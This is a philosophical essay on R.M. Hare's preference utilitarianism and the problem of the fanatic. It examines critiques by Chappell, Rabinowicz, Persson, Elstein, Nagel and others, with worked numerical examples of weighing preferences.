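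Chappell's Nazi relies on this. He imagines being a Jew, with a Jew's preferences, and agrees that he would feel horribly wronged and would oppose the Final Solution. "How misguided I would then be!" he concludes. Unlike the Nazi of 1963, who refused to leave his ideal behind, he has imagined a version of himself who lacks it, and he still prescribes that person's death. His prescription covers every case, including the one in which he is the victim and hates it, so it seems fully universal. Chappell points out that this willingness to include himself makes the Nazi a fanatic and not an amoralist.

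Chappell also gives the example of racist preferences. If I imagine having them, I don't want them satisfied in the imagined case. I hope instead that my racist self will meet a wider range of people and change his mind. Rabinowicz makes a similar point about sadism. If I were sadistic, I would want to hurt people. I can know this and still not want my sadistic self to hurt anyone, because I judge the preference corrupt and don't endorse it.

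In a 1990 paper that Rønnow-Rasmussen discusses, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith use the example of Socrates, a much more attractive figure than Chappell's Nazi. Socrates has decided to drink the hemlock because he thinks it is the only virtuous thing to do, and his friends badly want him not to. He realizes that in their position he would want the same. But he thinks they fail to see that drinking it is virtuous, and that he would fail to see it too in their place, so he discounts what he would want. His reasoning is the same as the Nazi's, but most readers will probably find it respectable.

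Rønnow-Rasmussen has two answers to this. One is that Socrates relies on a moral conviction, that drinking the hemlock is virtuous, and Hare bans such convictions from critical thinking. The other is that Pettit and Smith describe Socrates as merely believing that he would want something different in his friends' place, and then ask why that belief should move him. According to Hare, if Socrates really represented his friends' situation to himself, he would acquire a preference as strong as theirs instead of considering theirs from the outside. This is a fair account of what Hare thought, but it can't be used to defend conditional reflection, which it assumes.

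### Hare's reply

Chappell first accused Hare of confusing the two statements about wanting, but added a correction after readers pointed out that Hare had carefully distinguished them. Hare holds that if I fully know what I would want in a situation, I now have the same preference about that situation. I can say "I shall be wanting the whipping to stop" and feel nothing, but he thinks that unless I now want not to be whipped in that situation, I am not really thinking what it would be like. By the same reasoning, if Chappell's Nazi has no preference at all against being gassed as a Jew who wants to live, he hasn't fully imagined the Jew's situation, even if he says he has.

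This is quite persuasive for suffering. Chappell partly concedes it, allowing that vividly appreciating suffering arguably involves some aversion to it. If someone claimed to know exactly what burning feels like and to have no objection to it, we would probably wonder whether he really knew.

It is less persuasive for the sadist and the racist, since we don't usually think that people who reject racist preferences must have failed to understand them. But Hare has a better answer than insisting that they have. He says that whoever thinks of another person as "I" prescribes, other things being equal, that this person's preferences be satisfied. When I imagine being the sadist, other things are not equal, because someone else must suffer for the sadist to get his way. I may have acquired a preference on the sadist's side without noticing it, because my preferences on the victim's side are so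 much stronger.

We can test this with a case that has no victim. Suppose the sadist would be fully satisfied by a film in which actors pretend to be in pain. Do I now want to be given the film in the hypothetical case where I am that sadist? Many people would say that they do, at least slightly, which gives Hare's answer some support. Others would say, as Chappell does about the racist, that they want to be cured, not gratified. Hare could reply that their ideal of what a person should be like has outweighed the acquired preference, but he would have to assume that they had acquired the preference in the first place, and it is unclear whether anything could count against that assumption.

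If Hare is right about this, the sadist and the racist aren't counterexamples. Hare can also accept as true the Nazi's report that, all things considered, he wants the extermination to go ahead even in the case where he is a Jew. Hare can still say that the Nazi has acquired a strong preference against it, which his ideal has defeated for now. Whether the ideal ought to defeat that preference depends on which is stronger. The Nazi therefore needn't immediately feel that his ideal is hateful, but the argument does require him to have acquired the victim's preference at its full strength, which is much more than the "some aversion" that Chappell was willing to grant.

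The fanatic will probably say that the victim's preferences don't deserve to count. Peter Singer argued that, on Hare's own theory, the fanatic has no basis for saying so. Hare was a non-cognitivist, meaning he thought moral judgements express attitudes rather than state facts. If there are no moral facts, the Nazi can't claim that his ideal is true and that the Jew's wish to live is a mistake. Both are preferences, and neither ranks above the other.

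Chappell reports and accepts Singer's argument but thinks the Nazi doesn't need a basis. On a non-cognitivist view preferences don't have to be justified, so the Nazi can just have a higher-order preference, a preference about preferences. He wants anti-Nazi preferences to be frustrated, whoever has them, even if he comes to have them himself. A reader objected that someone who gives other people's interests so little weight hasn't really universalized his judgement. Chappell replied that this would make preference utilitarianism part of the definition of universalizing, and would interest only people who are already preference utilitarians.

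Both Singer and Chappell seem to be right, and what follows depends on whether the principle of conditional reflection is true. If it is, the Nazi acquires his victim's preference whether or not he approves of it. His higher-order preference is then just one more thing he wants, and by Singer's point, he cannot give it a special rank. If the principle is false, the Nazi may never acquire the victim's preference. Singer's point then removes one excuse for lacking it but gives him no reason to acquire it.

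### Whether I might have been Napoleon

Step 2 requires the persecutor to suppose that he is somebody else altogether, and some critics doubt that anyone can do this. Taylor argued that nothing would count as Smith's being Napoleon. On his view, imagining a situation means imagining that it obtains, so nobody can imagine one that can't obtain. Harry Silverstein thought that imagining being a person with very different attitudes and desires was as unintelligible as imagining being an animal.

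Hare replied that the problem comes from using names. A name such as "Jones" brings some of Jones's properties with it, so it may well be contradictory to suppose that Jones has all of Smith's properties. But "I" brings almost no properties with it. If someone put a sign on a stove that read "I am hot", we would understand that "I" meant the stove. So Jones can say "If I were in Smith's precise situation" without contradicting himself, even where "If Jones were in Smith's precise situation" would be a contradiction.

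Zeno Vendler was willing to accept something like this about the word, but he denied that it shows there is a bare self that could have lived any life. According to Vendler, when I imagine being Fidel Castro, I imagine this same world, and "I merely switch perspectives on it." I don't transfer anything of mine into Castro's body. Hare insisted that a world in which he was Napoleon would be a different world, although it would have all the same universal properties. He thought he could even consider being a mountain or a tree, but he saw no point in it because he couldn't care what happened to him in that case.

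The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Hare should have talked about imagining what it was like to be Napoleon, and avoided the claim that he might have been Napoleon. Imagining this may be enough to give one mixed feelings about the result of Waterloo. But Hare wanted the persecutor's principle to apply to the persecutor himself. This requires a possible situation in which he is the victim, or is at least exactly like her in every relevant way.

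Rabinowicz thinks that Vendler's view, if correct, does more damage than Vendler realised. Conditional reflection is plausible because we care about ourselves, including in situations we might find ourselves in. But the self we care about is presumably a particular person, not an empty point of view that anybody's experiences could fill. If imagining being John only means looking at the actual world from his perspective, I am not imagining anything that might happen to me, so my concern for myself doesn't apply. Coetzee reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that the motives Hare expects a person to adopt as his own when he reverses roles are not properly states of that person, and that the theory therefore lacks a motive where it needs one.

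This objection is especially serious when the person reversing roles is a fanatic. If he imagines himself as a Jew who still holds the fanatic's ideal, he can easily recognise himself and have ordinary fears about what will happen to him. But he already passes this test. To defeat him, Hare must ask him to imagine having none of his memories, loyalties or convictions. The more completely he imagines this, the more easily he can ask why he should regard that person as himself. A man who thinks his ideal is the most important thing about him will probably ask this sooner than most.

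Hare could answer that we care what happens to us even after we have changed greatly. If a doctor told me that I would lose my memory and my convictions tomorrow and be in agony the day after, I would still dread the agony. That seems true, and it suggests that self-concern doesn't depend on keeping one's ideals. But the person in agony would still have my body, and his life would continue mine, whereas the persecutor shares neither a body nor a history with his victim.

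### Weaker principles

Rabinowicz proposes that we qualify conditional reflection to exclude preferences we judge to be corrupt or irrational, and that we perhaps treat it as a requirement of rationality rather than a conceptual truth. It would then describe people whose preferences are ideally integrated and who trust the preferences they would have in other circumstances. Someone who violated it would be less than perfectly rational, but he would not be misusing the word "I" or failing to know something.

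Any such requirement needs an argument, and Rabinowicz looks for one in the theory of belief. Bas van Fraassen defended a reflection principle for beliefs: if I know what I would believe in a certain situation, I am committed to believing it now, on the supposition that the situation obtains. He showed that a bookmaker can offer anyone who breaks this principle a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Rabinowicz once suggested that a similar argument might work for preferences. But the argument works only if there is some chance that the situation will arise. The chance that I shall occupy exactly another person's position, with all his characteristics, is zero, so the Nazi will never have to settle a bet on what should happen if he is one of his own victims.

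The comparison with belief also helps explain why people disagree about the principle. It makes sense to trust the beliefs I would have after learning something new, but not the beliefs I would have after being brainwashed. Chappell's Nazi thinks of becoming a Jew as something like brainwashing, since he would lose the ability to see what matters. Hare thinks of it as learning something. Hare is surely right about suffering, because the prisoner in the camp knows what the camp is like and the Nazi mostly doesn't. It is harder to say that the prisoner also knows something the Nazi doesn't about how much the ideal is worth, and a non-cognitivist can't say this at all.

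Daskal proposes a different restriction. Hare took prescriptions to be expressions of preferences, so he applied the principle of conditional reflection to both. Daskal separates them and is unsure whether the principle holds for preferences, because we may be able to keep a critical distance from what we would want. His version of the argument uses "evaluatively informed" tendencies to prescribe, roughly the prescriptions people are inclined to make when they understand the values at stake. Suppose years of conditioning have taught someone that her own welfare hardly matters. Under Hare's principle, I would acquire her low opinion of her interests, but under Daskal's version I may have to give them more weight than she does. He offers this as part of a larger argument for utilitarian conclusions, alongside the work of Gibbard and the economist John Harsanyi.

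Daskal's treatment of the conditioned woman seems better than Hare's. But it relies on the reasoner's own view of what counts as evaluatively informed, which is dangerous when the reasoner is a fanatic. The Nazi takes his victims to be ignorant of the highest values. Rabinowicz's qualification has the same weakness if each of us may decide which preferences are corrupt, because a rule that lets me set aside the sadist's preferences on that ground also lets the Nazi set aside the Jew's.

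To prevent this, Hare needs a filter that the fanatic can't adjust to suit his ideal. He already had one in an idea he took from the philosopher Richard Brandt, that the preferences that count are those people would have after full exposure to logic and the facts. A racist's wish that rests on false beliefs about other races would not survive such exposure, but a prisoner's wish to live would. The Nazi can't exclude the prisoner's wish by calling it unpatriotic, because being unpatriotic is not a mistake of fact or logic. A well-informed sadist's preferences would still count, so Hare would have to rely on the victims' preferences to outweigh them. Daskal has doubts about combining Brandt's idea with conditional reflection, and it would often be impossible to say what somebody would want if they knew everything. But we hardly need to know that about the Nazi's victims to conclude that they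 would want to live.

With this filter, the argument against the fanatic still needs a very strong principle. The principle has to cover the wish to go on living as well as the aversion to pain, and it has to give the fanatic each of these preferences as strongly as the victim has it. For Hare to say that a fully informed and logical fanatic could not reject the utilitarian answer, it must also be true that anyone who lacks these preferences has made a mistake. If people who vividly grasp what suffering is like nearly always acquire some aversion to it, most persecutors would hesitate, but this weaker principle would not show that Chappell's Nazi has made a mistake. To show that, Hare needs either his account of "I", which has serious problems, or an argument that it is irrational not to care what happens to oneself as a completely different person, which neither he nor Rabinowicz gives.

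## How the victims' preferences are weighed against the ideal

Suppose conditional reflection is true after all. The fanatic imagines being each of the people he wants to kill, and in each case he acquires a preference, as strong as theirs, against being killed if he were in their position. He still has his ideal. Wanting two incompatible things isn't a mistake in itself, so Hare needs a reason why the fanatic should give up the ideal rather than the new preferences.

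Hare's reason is that the fanatic now has conflicting preferences of his own, and should settle the conflict as he settles any other, by going with the stronger side. This works only if he can compare the strength of his ideal with that of his other preferences, and if the preferences he has acquired from his victims combine against it. Hare's critics have found those acquired preferences surprisingly hard to combine.

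### What an ideal weighs

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare hadn't settled how much an ideal should count against what other people want. Lebon finds three possible rules in the book. The person judging could weigh his own ideals against everyone's ordinary wants, ignore ideals and weigh only ordinary wants, or weigh all preferences together, including other people's ideals. Under the first rule, he can still be a fanatic. In *Moral Thinking*, Hare in effect chose the third.

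Hare weighs preferences only by their strength and number, so an ideal gets no extra weight for being noble or sacred, or for being about the whole of society. The Nazi's ideal covers every Jew who will ever live, but it is still one man's preference, and its scope doesn't make it stronger. His victims' ideals count too. A woman who wants to live and also believes that nobody should be killed for their ancestry has two preferences against the persecution, and a bystander in another country who shares her belief has one. Hare treats the liberal's ideal the same way, so the preferences for toleration must also outweigh those against it by strength and number.

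### The bicycle and the car

Hare shows how the weighing works with an ordinary example. A motorist wants to park in a space where there is a bicycle. In the first case, the bicycle is his own. Moving it is moderately inconvenient and not being able to park is highly inconvenient, so he moves it.

Now suppose that the bicycle belongs to someone else, who would mildly prefer the motorist to leave it alone. If the motorist fully knows this preference, he acquires an equally strong preference about what should happen if he were the cyclist. Both preferences are now his, and Hare sees no reason to treat them differently from the two he had when he owned the bicycle. The wish to park is stronger, so he ought to move the bicycle. If the motorist were instead the cyclist and could stop the driver from moving it, his acquired desire to park would be stronger than his original desire to leave the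 bicycle where it was. He would again conclude that it ought to be moved, even though this judgement now goes against him. Hare thinks every conflict between people can be turned into a conflict within one person in this way, provided that person knows enough about what the others want.

We can apply this to a fanatic with one victim by giving each preference a number, positive if it favours the persecution and negative if it opposes it. If the fanatic's ideal counts for +10 and his victim's wish to live counts for −12, he has to give up the ideal, but he doesn't have to if her wish counts for only −6.

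The numbers make sense only if we can measure different people's preferences on one scale, which Hare more or less took for granted. In *R.M. Hare Moral Thinking*, a critical notice of the book, Chandler (1985) points out problems with the two obvious measures. If strength is how intensely someone feels a desire, it is unclear whether we can compare one person's desires with another's, and people don't always act on the desire they feel most. If strength is how much a desire influences behaviour, nobody can know before acting which of their own desires is strongest. The choice of measure matters for fanatics, because an official who feels nothing in particular about his work may still devote his whole life to it. Most of the critics discussed here grant Hare his scale but argue that his conclusion still doesn't follow.

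### Preferences about different situations

When the motorist owns the bicycle, his two preferences are about the same event and conflict, because he wants the space but also wants to leave the bicycle where it is. When the bicycle is someone else's, he wants it moved in the actual situation, where he is the driver, and left alone in an imaginary situation where he is the cyclist. Moving it satisfies the first preference without frustrating the second. Michael McDermott made this objection in 1983, and G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson pressed versions of it in 1984 and 1989. Rabinowicz calls it the no-conflict problem. A fanatic could use it to argue that he objects to being killed in the case where he is his victim, but that he is not his victim, so killing her doesn't go against anything he wants.

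Hare has a reply for cases involving only two people. Elstein, who defends Hare's theory in *Prescriptions and Universalizability* (2013), thinks that Schueler overlooked it. If the motorist judges that he ought to move the bicycle, universalizability commits him to prescribing the same thing for the case in which he is the cyclist. There, his prescription does conflict with the preference he has acquired, and the stronger one prevails. Rabinowicz describes this as extrapolation. The motorist tries extending his preference about one situation to the other, and if it is outweighed there, he tries extending the other preference back.

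A fanatic doesn't have to extend his preference to the case where he is the victim. His ideal is universal, so he already wants the persecution to happen in that case, and this conflicts with his victim's preference as soon as he acquires hers. He can't avoid the conflict by saying that nothing he wants opposes his ideal. But if he has more than one victim, he can use another version of the objection, which Persson raised and Elstein accepts.

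Suppose that a fanatic holds his ideal at +10 and that each of four victims opposes the persecution at −6. The fanatic has to consider five situations, the actual one and four in which he has changed places with one of the victims:

- In his own place, he has the ideal at +10 and nothing against it.
- In each victim's place, he has the ideal at +10 and that victim's preference at −6, so the ideal wins.

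The ideal prevails in all five situations. Yet adding up what the five people want gives 10 − 24 = −14, so preference utilitarianism forbids the persecution. The fanatic never weighs the victims' combined preferences against his ideal, because he has acquired each preference for a different imaginary situation. The result would be the same with four million victims at −6 each, because he would still compare each victim's preference with the ideal separately.

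This would seriously damage Hare's argument, since fanatics tend to have many victims. Comparing people one at a time can also go wrong in the opposite direction. Lebon imagines a convict who wants to stay out of prison a hundred times as much as each of the other 999,999 people in the country wants him jailed. A judge who imagines being the convict may be unable to prescribe prison, although the others' preferences add up to almost ten thousand times the convict's. To get utilitarian answers in either case, Hare has to apply everyone's preferences to the same situation.

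### The veil of ignorance

Persson suggested one way of doing this. Once the fanatic has acquired his victims' preferences, he should pretend not to know which of the five situations is actual and treat them as equally likely. This is a "veil of ignorance", a device made famous by Harsanyi and the political philosopher John Rawls. The fanatic then has one chance in five of an outcome he values at +10 and four chances in five of one he values at −6. The expected value is 10/5 − 24/5 = −2.8, so he rejects the persecution.

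Gibbard (2006), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, describes a theorem by Harsanyi that supports this method. If someone chooses rules for a society while assuming an equal chance of being anyone in it, and their preferences among risky options are coherent, they will choose the rules with the greatest total utility. But "utility" here means how good the chooser thinks it would be to be each person, and two choosers may disagree about that.

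Gibbard imagines two people, Ida and Jay, and two ways of organising their society. The first gives Ida 9 points and Jay 1, while the second gives Ida 5 and Jay 3. Behind the veil, Ida prefers the first, which averages 5 against the second's 4. But 4 of her 9 points come from a big funeral. Jay doesn't care about funerals, and he sees no value in getting one even if he turns out to be Ida. To him the first arrangement is worth only 5 as Ida and 1 as Jay, an average of 3, so he prefers the second.

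The fanatic can disagree with his victims behind the veil in much the same way, though much more is at stake. If he keeps his ideal there, he still wants the persecution at +10 in each case where he is a victim. Subtracting the victim's 6 leaves +4. His expected value is then (10 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4)/5 = +5.2, so he votes for persecution even though he doesn't know who he is. He must also leave his ideal out when he considers the victims' positions, so that it counts only once, as the preference of the one person who holds it.

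In *Moral Thinking*, Hare says that when we estimate other people's preferences, we must leave out our own present preferences. Our preferences get the same weight as anyone else's, even though we are the ones doing the thinking. The rule is fair, but a fanatic will ask what obliges him to accept it. If he counts his ideal again in each person's situation, he is only reporting what he wants to happen there.

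Persson raised a different objection. Hare wanted to base morality on reason, which requires us to use all the relevant information we have, but the veil requires us to ignore some of it. Rabinowicz puts the objection as "pretence in, pretence out", meaning that if the fanatic only pretends to accept a premise, he can only pretend to accept the conclusion. He knows which of the five people he is, and he could agree that persecution would be a bad gamble for someone who didn't know.

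Hare agreed that the veil did not belong in his argument, although he thought it led to the right answers. He had claimed in the 1970s that people choosing behind a veil just thick enough to make them impartial would reach practically the same conclusions as his theory. He offered Persson a different solution in 1989, but neither Rabinowicz nor Elstein thinks it works.

### The smallest change of mind

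In 1996 Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed a repair that involves no pretending. After the thought experiments, the fanatic's preferences about the five situations form the list (+10, −6, −6, −6, −6). To make a moral judgement, he needs the same preference about all five, so he must replace the list with (x, x, x, x, x). Rabinowicz and Strömberg say he should choose the x that changes his existing preferences least, much as someone who learns a surprising fact should revise their other beliefs no more than they have to.

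This requires a way of measuring the size of a change. They treat each list as a point in space, with one dimension for each situation, and measure the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between points. The fanatic then has to minimise

(x − 10)² + 4(x + 6)².

The derivative is 2(x − 10) + 8(x + 6), which is zero when x = −2.8. This is the mean of the original list, and the mean minimises Euclidean distance for any list of numbers. Keeping the ideal at full strength in all five situations would be a change of size 32, compared with 16 for adopting the victims' −6 throughout and about 14.3 for settling on −2.8. Since the mean is negative whenever the total is, the smallest change always gives the utilitarian answer on whether to persecute.

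The method also works when there are more than two options. A fanatic might be able to kill people, expel them, force them to convert or leave them alone. Rabinowicz and Strömberg proved that he should then average his preferences about each option and choose the one with the highest average.

It is less clear why someone should change their preferences as little as possible. Giving up a belief without good reason means giving up something one takes to be true, but Rabinowicz points out that preferences aren't like this unless they are beliefs about what is valuable, which Hare denied. He suggests that the reason might be mental economy, since large changes are harder than small ones. But that doesn't help against a fanatic, who would probably find it much harder to give up an ideal he has lived by for thirty years than to let the four preferences he acquired this afternoon fade. Rabinowicz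 and Strömberg rule this out by requiring the measure to favour no position over any other. That requirement comes from universalizability, as they understand it, and not from mental economy.

The repair also depends on entering the ideal in the list only once. If the fanatic records everything he wants about each situation, his list is (+10, +4, +4, +4, +4), and the smallest change takes him to +5.2. He reached the same figure behind the veil when he kept his ideal there, and Hare again needs his rule about leaving our own preferences out.

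### Other ways of measuring the change

City-block distance is an alternative to Euclidean distance. It is the sum of the separate differences, like the distance a taxi drives on a grid of streets. Rabinowicz shows that the argument for preference utilitarianism fails with this measure.

Suppose that three people mildly favour a persecution, at +2 each, and that the two people they would persecute oppose it at −6 each. Someone who imagines being all five has the preferences (+2, +2, +2, −6, −6), which total −6 and average −1.2. The smallest change on the Euclidean measure moves every preference to −1.2, so this person ends up opposing the persecution. On the city-block measure, moving every preference to +2 takes a total change of 16, because three stay the same and two move by 8. Moving them all to −1.2 would take 19.2, and moving them all to −6 would take 24. The smallest change is therefore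 to +2, and the person ends up prescribing the persecution.

The two measures differ in how much a strong preference can affect the result. When we square the differences, each further step away from a preference adds more to the total than the last, so one very strong preference can pull the result a long way. When we only add the differences, every step adds the same amount, and the result depends on how many preferences lie on each side, much as in a vote. If the two victims' opposition rose from −6 to −600, the mean would fall to −238.8, but the smallest city-block change would still be to +2. Under the city-block measure, a majority with a slight dislike of a minority could always prevail, however much the minority suffered.

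Rabinowicz mentions a third measure, which considers only the largest single difference. It gives the value halfway between the two extremes. Here is how the rules compare in the two examples:

| Rule | One fanatic at +10, four victims at −6 | Three supporters at +2, two victims at −6 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding everyone's preferences | −14 (forbids) | −6 (forbids) |
| Smallest Euclidean change | −2.8 (forbids) | −1.2 (forbids) |
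| Smallest city-block change | −6 (forbids) | +2 (prescribes) |
| Smallest largest difference | +2 (prescribes) | −2 (forbids) |

Under the last rule, a single fanatic could defeat any number of victims, as long as no victim opposed him more strongly than he held his ideal. All three measures are impartial because they treat every position alike, so we can't choose among them on impartiality alone.

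Rabinowicz found it puzzling that the Euclidean measure is the one that gives the utilitarian answer. Its heavy penalty on large differences seems to reflect a concern for fairness, since it avoids results very far from what any one person wants, whereas utilitarians care only about the total. He wrote that he wished he knew the explanation. Part of it may be that the penalty for moving away from a preference has to rise in just this way for each preference to influence the result in proportion to its strength, as utilitarians want.

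Elstein suggests a reason for preferring the Euclidean measure, which is that we let a particularly strong preference count for proportionately more when our own preferences conflict, and should do the same when deciding for several people. Most people do seem to weigh their own preferences this way. But this argument justifies the measure by its agreement with ordinary weighing, so the ordinary weighing supports the conclusion. If we can justify weighing other people's preferences as we weigh our own, we don't need to measure changes of mind at all.

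### Turning each preference into a moral reason

Elstein's own repair returns to ordinary weighing. Hare universalizes the agent's initial judgement and then tests it against one acquired preference at a time. Elstein universalizes every preference first. The fanatic takes the preference he acquired by imagining the first victim's position and applies it to all five situations, including the actual one, since they have the same universal properties. He does the same with the preferences he acquired from the other three victims. For each situation, he now has one preference for the persecution at +10 and four against it at −6 each. These do conflict, because they are about the same event, and they add up to −14.

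This repair has an advantage when the person judging is a fanatic. His ideal is already a single preference that applies to all five situations, so it counts once in each, and there is no temptation to count it again for every victim. This avoids the problem that pushed the other two repairs to +5.2.

Someone who universalizes all five preferences seems to accept contradictory judgements, that he ought to persecute and that he ought not to. Rabinowicz explains that these judgements are *pro tanto*, meaning that each counts for or against the act without settling the matter. Hare never used *pro tanto* judgements, only *prima facie* ones, which seem to hold at first sight but may turn out not to apply. Elstein thought he was reporting Hare's argument until Rabinowicz persuaded him that he was partly reconstructing it. Lebon quotes a passage from the end of *Moral Thinking* that is very close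 to Elstein's version, which is some evidence for Elstein's first impression. Hare writes there that since morality allows no relevant difference between "I" and "he", I must prescribe that the other person's preferences be satisfied. This prescription then has to compete with others, but he thinks "it is enough to have secured it a place in the competition".

Rabinowicz prefers this repair to his own, but he asks why I should universalize a preference about what should happen if I were someone else. Moral judgements are universalizable, but such a preference isn't yet a moral judgement. Elstein answers that when I let a preference count towards my overall moral judgement, I treat it as a moral reason, and that moral reasons are universal.

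This is a good answer for someone who already thinks the preference should count. Lebon describes a doctor who doesn't. The doctor believes life must be preserved wherever possible, and is deciding whether to let a disabled newborn baby die. He thinks that in the baby's place he would want to die, and may even admit that this preference is stronger than his own preference for preserving life. But he thinks that what a preference is for matters as well as how strong it is. He isn't being selfish, and he can sincerely prescribe that the baby should live, whether he turns out to be the doctor or the baby.

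Hare could reply, as Singer did about the Nazi, that if there are no moral facts, the doctor's view about which preferences matter is only a preference. But this doesn't oblige the doctor to weigh preferences by their strength. It shows only that he can't defend his view by claiming that it is true. For the same reason, Hare can't claim that weighing by strength reflects a moral fact, so he has to show that the logic of "ought" requires it.

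Vendler thought none of these repairs was needed. If imagining being someone else only switches perspectives on the actual situation, as he held, all five preferences are about the same event and conflict from the start. But this seems to prove too much. Elstein observes that Vendler makes no use of universalizability, and even says he can't see why Hare wants it. Without universalizability, anyone who fully understood what other people wanted would have to weigh their preferences equally with his own, whether or not he was making a moral judgement, and Hare never claimed that. Elstein thinks Vendler relies on a separate principle, that we should be indifferent between the perspectives of the people involved. That is a substantive moral principle, and a fanatic could reject it.

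Elstein also thinks Hare can accept Vendler's account of imagination without accepting Vendler's argument. We can distinguish the world from a point of view within it, and take conditional reflection and universalizability to be about points of view. The fanatic and his victim then occupy different positions in the same world, and Elstein's repair works as before.

### Whether adding is a matter of logic

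Thomas Nagel made a more basic objection when he reviewed *Moral Thinking* for the London Review of Books in 1982. He thought Hare had "smuggled a moral intuition into his analysis of moral language". The intuition, which the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had stated openly, is that I ought not to prefer my own lesser good to the greater good of another. Nagel thought it perfectly respectable, but said that some people don't share it and that they aren't making a mistake about language.

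Nagel gives the example of a libertarian and a socialist who disagree about taxing people to support poor single mothers. The libertarian thinks the tax would be wrong even if he were one of the mothers or one of their children. The socialist favours taxing the rich whoever they turn out to be. Both make universal prescriptions, and they disagree because they give different importance to liberty, equality and property. According to Hare, the meaning of "ought" commits both of them to finding out which system would best satisfy everyone's preferences. Nagel thinks most people would regard Hare's view as one more position in the dispute.

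Nagel finds two gaps in Hare's argument. The first is between what I would want in each person's position and what I want to happen when I consider all the positions together. Maximising average satisfaction is only one way to combine these wants, and Nagel doubts that it is always right even when only one person's interests are at stake. Someone may turn down a gamble with a better average because they can't bear the worst outcome. The second gap, which he thinks more important, is between what I want to happen universally and what I am prepared to prescribe universally. I could ask what anyone in the situation would have reason to do, instead of adding up preferences. The answer might allow people to give extra weight to their own concerns, or to care about only some of the interests of others.

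Gale reaches a similar conclusion from Hare's own definition of universalizability. If we weigh everyone's preferences equally in one case, we have to do so in every case like it, but the definition doesn't require us to weigh them equally in the first place. Hare's Nazi, for example, gives a Jew's wish to live far less weight than his own ideal, yet Hare said in 1963 that the Nazi's prescription was universal. Gale adds that Rawls's maximin principle, which gives priority to whoever is worst off, also satisfies Hare's requirements.

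In *Moral Thinking*, Hare argues that prescriptivity makes preferences relevant and that universalizability makes us count equal preferences equally, because a universal judgement can't pick out individuals. He returned to the issue in his comments in *Hare and Critics* (1988), which includes Nagel's paper on impartiality. By then he also had to answer J. L. Mackie, who had distinguished three stages of universalization. At the first stage, we ignore the mere fact that one person is not another. At the second, we imagine being in the other person's position, and at the third we also take on that person's preferences. Mackie thought that utilitarianism needed the third stage, but that only the first could plausibly belong to the logic of moral words.

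According to Elstein, Hare said that he had not changed his view of universalizability, and that the requirement to take on other people's preferences came from the concept of the self. Hare can therefore answer the charge that he smuggles in a moral intuition, since his argument uses none. It takes the rule about like cases from the meaning of "ought" and brings in the victims' preferences through the meaning of "I". The fanatic then has only to deal with his own conflicting preferences, as he does every day.

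Hare's answer is better than critics of his appeal to language might expect, but it explains where the preferences come from, not why the fanatic has to add them. The fanatic balances his own wants every day out of prudence, but neither "ought" nor "I" requires him to do the same with wants he has only on behalf of imaginary selves. Even if he does, he still has to decide whether to go by the total, the majority or the worst outcome. Nagel seems to be right that Hare needs a further premise.

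Some of Hare's allies more or less agree. In *Reasoning towards utilitarianism*, a chapter in the same collection, Singer (1990) proposes that Hare supplement his analysis of language with some of Mackie's arguments. Elstein, who finds it implausible that utilitarianism is true by definition, replaces Hare's appeal to language with an argument, adapted from Kant, that anyone who deliberates about what to do is already committed to universal principles. If his argument succeeds, the fanatic can't escape universalizability by giving up moral language, as an amoralist does. But a fanatic already accepts universalizability, and Elstein still has to persuade him to treat each victim's preference as a reason.

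A fanatic gains less from this gap than he might hope, because he also loses under most other ways of combining preferences. Under maximin, persecution is usually wrong even when almost everyone wants it, since the victims are normally the people who end up worst off. Persecution would still be wrong under a rule that allowed people to favour their own concerns somewhat, if there were enough victims. Under majority rule, the fanatic's ideal wins only if he has a majority. Under the rule that considers only the largest difference, the number of victims doesn't matter, but he loses as soon as one victim wants to live more than he wants her dead. To ensure that his ideal wins however many people oppose it and however strongly, he has to give it absolute priority. Hare can fairly call this an extreme demand, but he hasn't shown that it contradicts the meaning of "ought".

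## Whether consistent fanatics are rare

If a fanatic can give his ideal absolute priority without misusing "ought", Hare has to rely on his claim that hardly anyone does so with a full understanding of what it involves. This is a claim about people, so evidence could count against it. Hare is in effect predicting that people's inclinations will turn against persecution as they learn more, reason better and imagine the victims more fully, and that very few will keep an ideal that licenses it once they have done all three.

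By 1981 Hare was also predicting that an ideal that survived all this would almost never be strong enough to outweigh what the victims want.

The ideal experiment would correct committed persecutors' beliefs and reasoning, get them to imagine each victim's position completely, and see who still wanted to persecute. Nobody could run it, if only because nobody can check whether one person has fully grasped what it is like to be another, so the evidence we have is indirect.

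### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Hare borrowed his test of a rational preference from Brandt, who called it "cognitive psychotherapy" in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, it means confronting a desire with relevant information, called to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment and irrational otherwise.

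Brandt studied real therapies and concluded that information can change what people want. But he kept only the parts that rely on facts and logic. He ruled out the influence of prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and techniques such as relaxation, because any of these could pass on somebody else's values.

Suppose a man wants a minority expelled because he thinks they spread disease. He wants this as a means of preventing disease, and he should stop wanting it once he learns that they don't spread it. Brandt concentrated on intrinsic desires, which are for things wanted for their own sake, and a fanatic's ideal is a desire of this kind. If the man wants the minority gone whatever they do, no single fact will refute him. To test his desire, he would have to keep reminding himself how these people live and what expulsion would do to them, and see whether he still wanted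 it.

Brandt accepted that, by his definition, desires learned so firmly in early childhood that nothing will extinguish them count as rational. Sennett objects that an alcoholic's desire to drink would then be rational even if he goes on drinking after losing his job and his family, and so would the desires of a severely psychotic patient whom no therapist can reach with facts. A fanatic brought up in his ideal from infancy could pass Brandt's test in the same way, although the facts had no more effect on him than on the alcoholic.

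Sennett suggests that we might call desires non-rational if exposure to facts neither weakens nor strengthens them. The fanatic's ideal in such a case seems non-rational in this sense. His failure to change would neither show that he had made a mistake nor count in favour of his ideal. This makes Hare's claim harder to assess, because we have to decide whether such people are pure fanatics. If they are, the number of pure fanatics depends partly on how many children grow up this way.

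Another difficulty comes from Nietzsche's claim that critical reflection undermines our commitments to values in general, which Katsafanas discusses in *The Fanatic and the Last Man*. We can either reflect and let our commitments weaken, or shield some of them from reflection, as the fanatic does. If Nietzsche was right, a Nazi's ideal might well weaken under Brandt's treatment, but so might a liberal's devotion to toleration. Exposure to facts would support Hare only if it weakened persecuting ideals more than humane ones.

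### Money, apologies and sacred values

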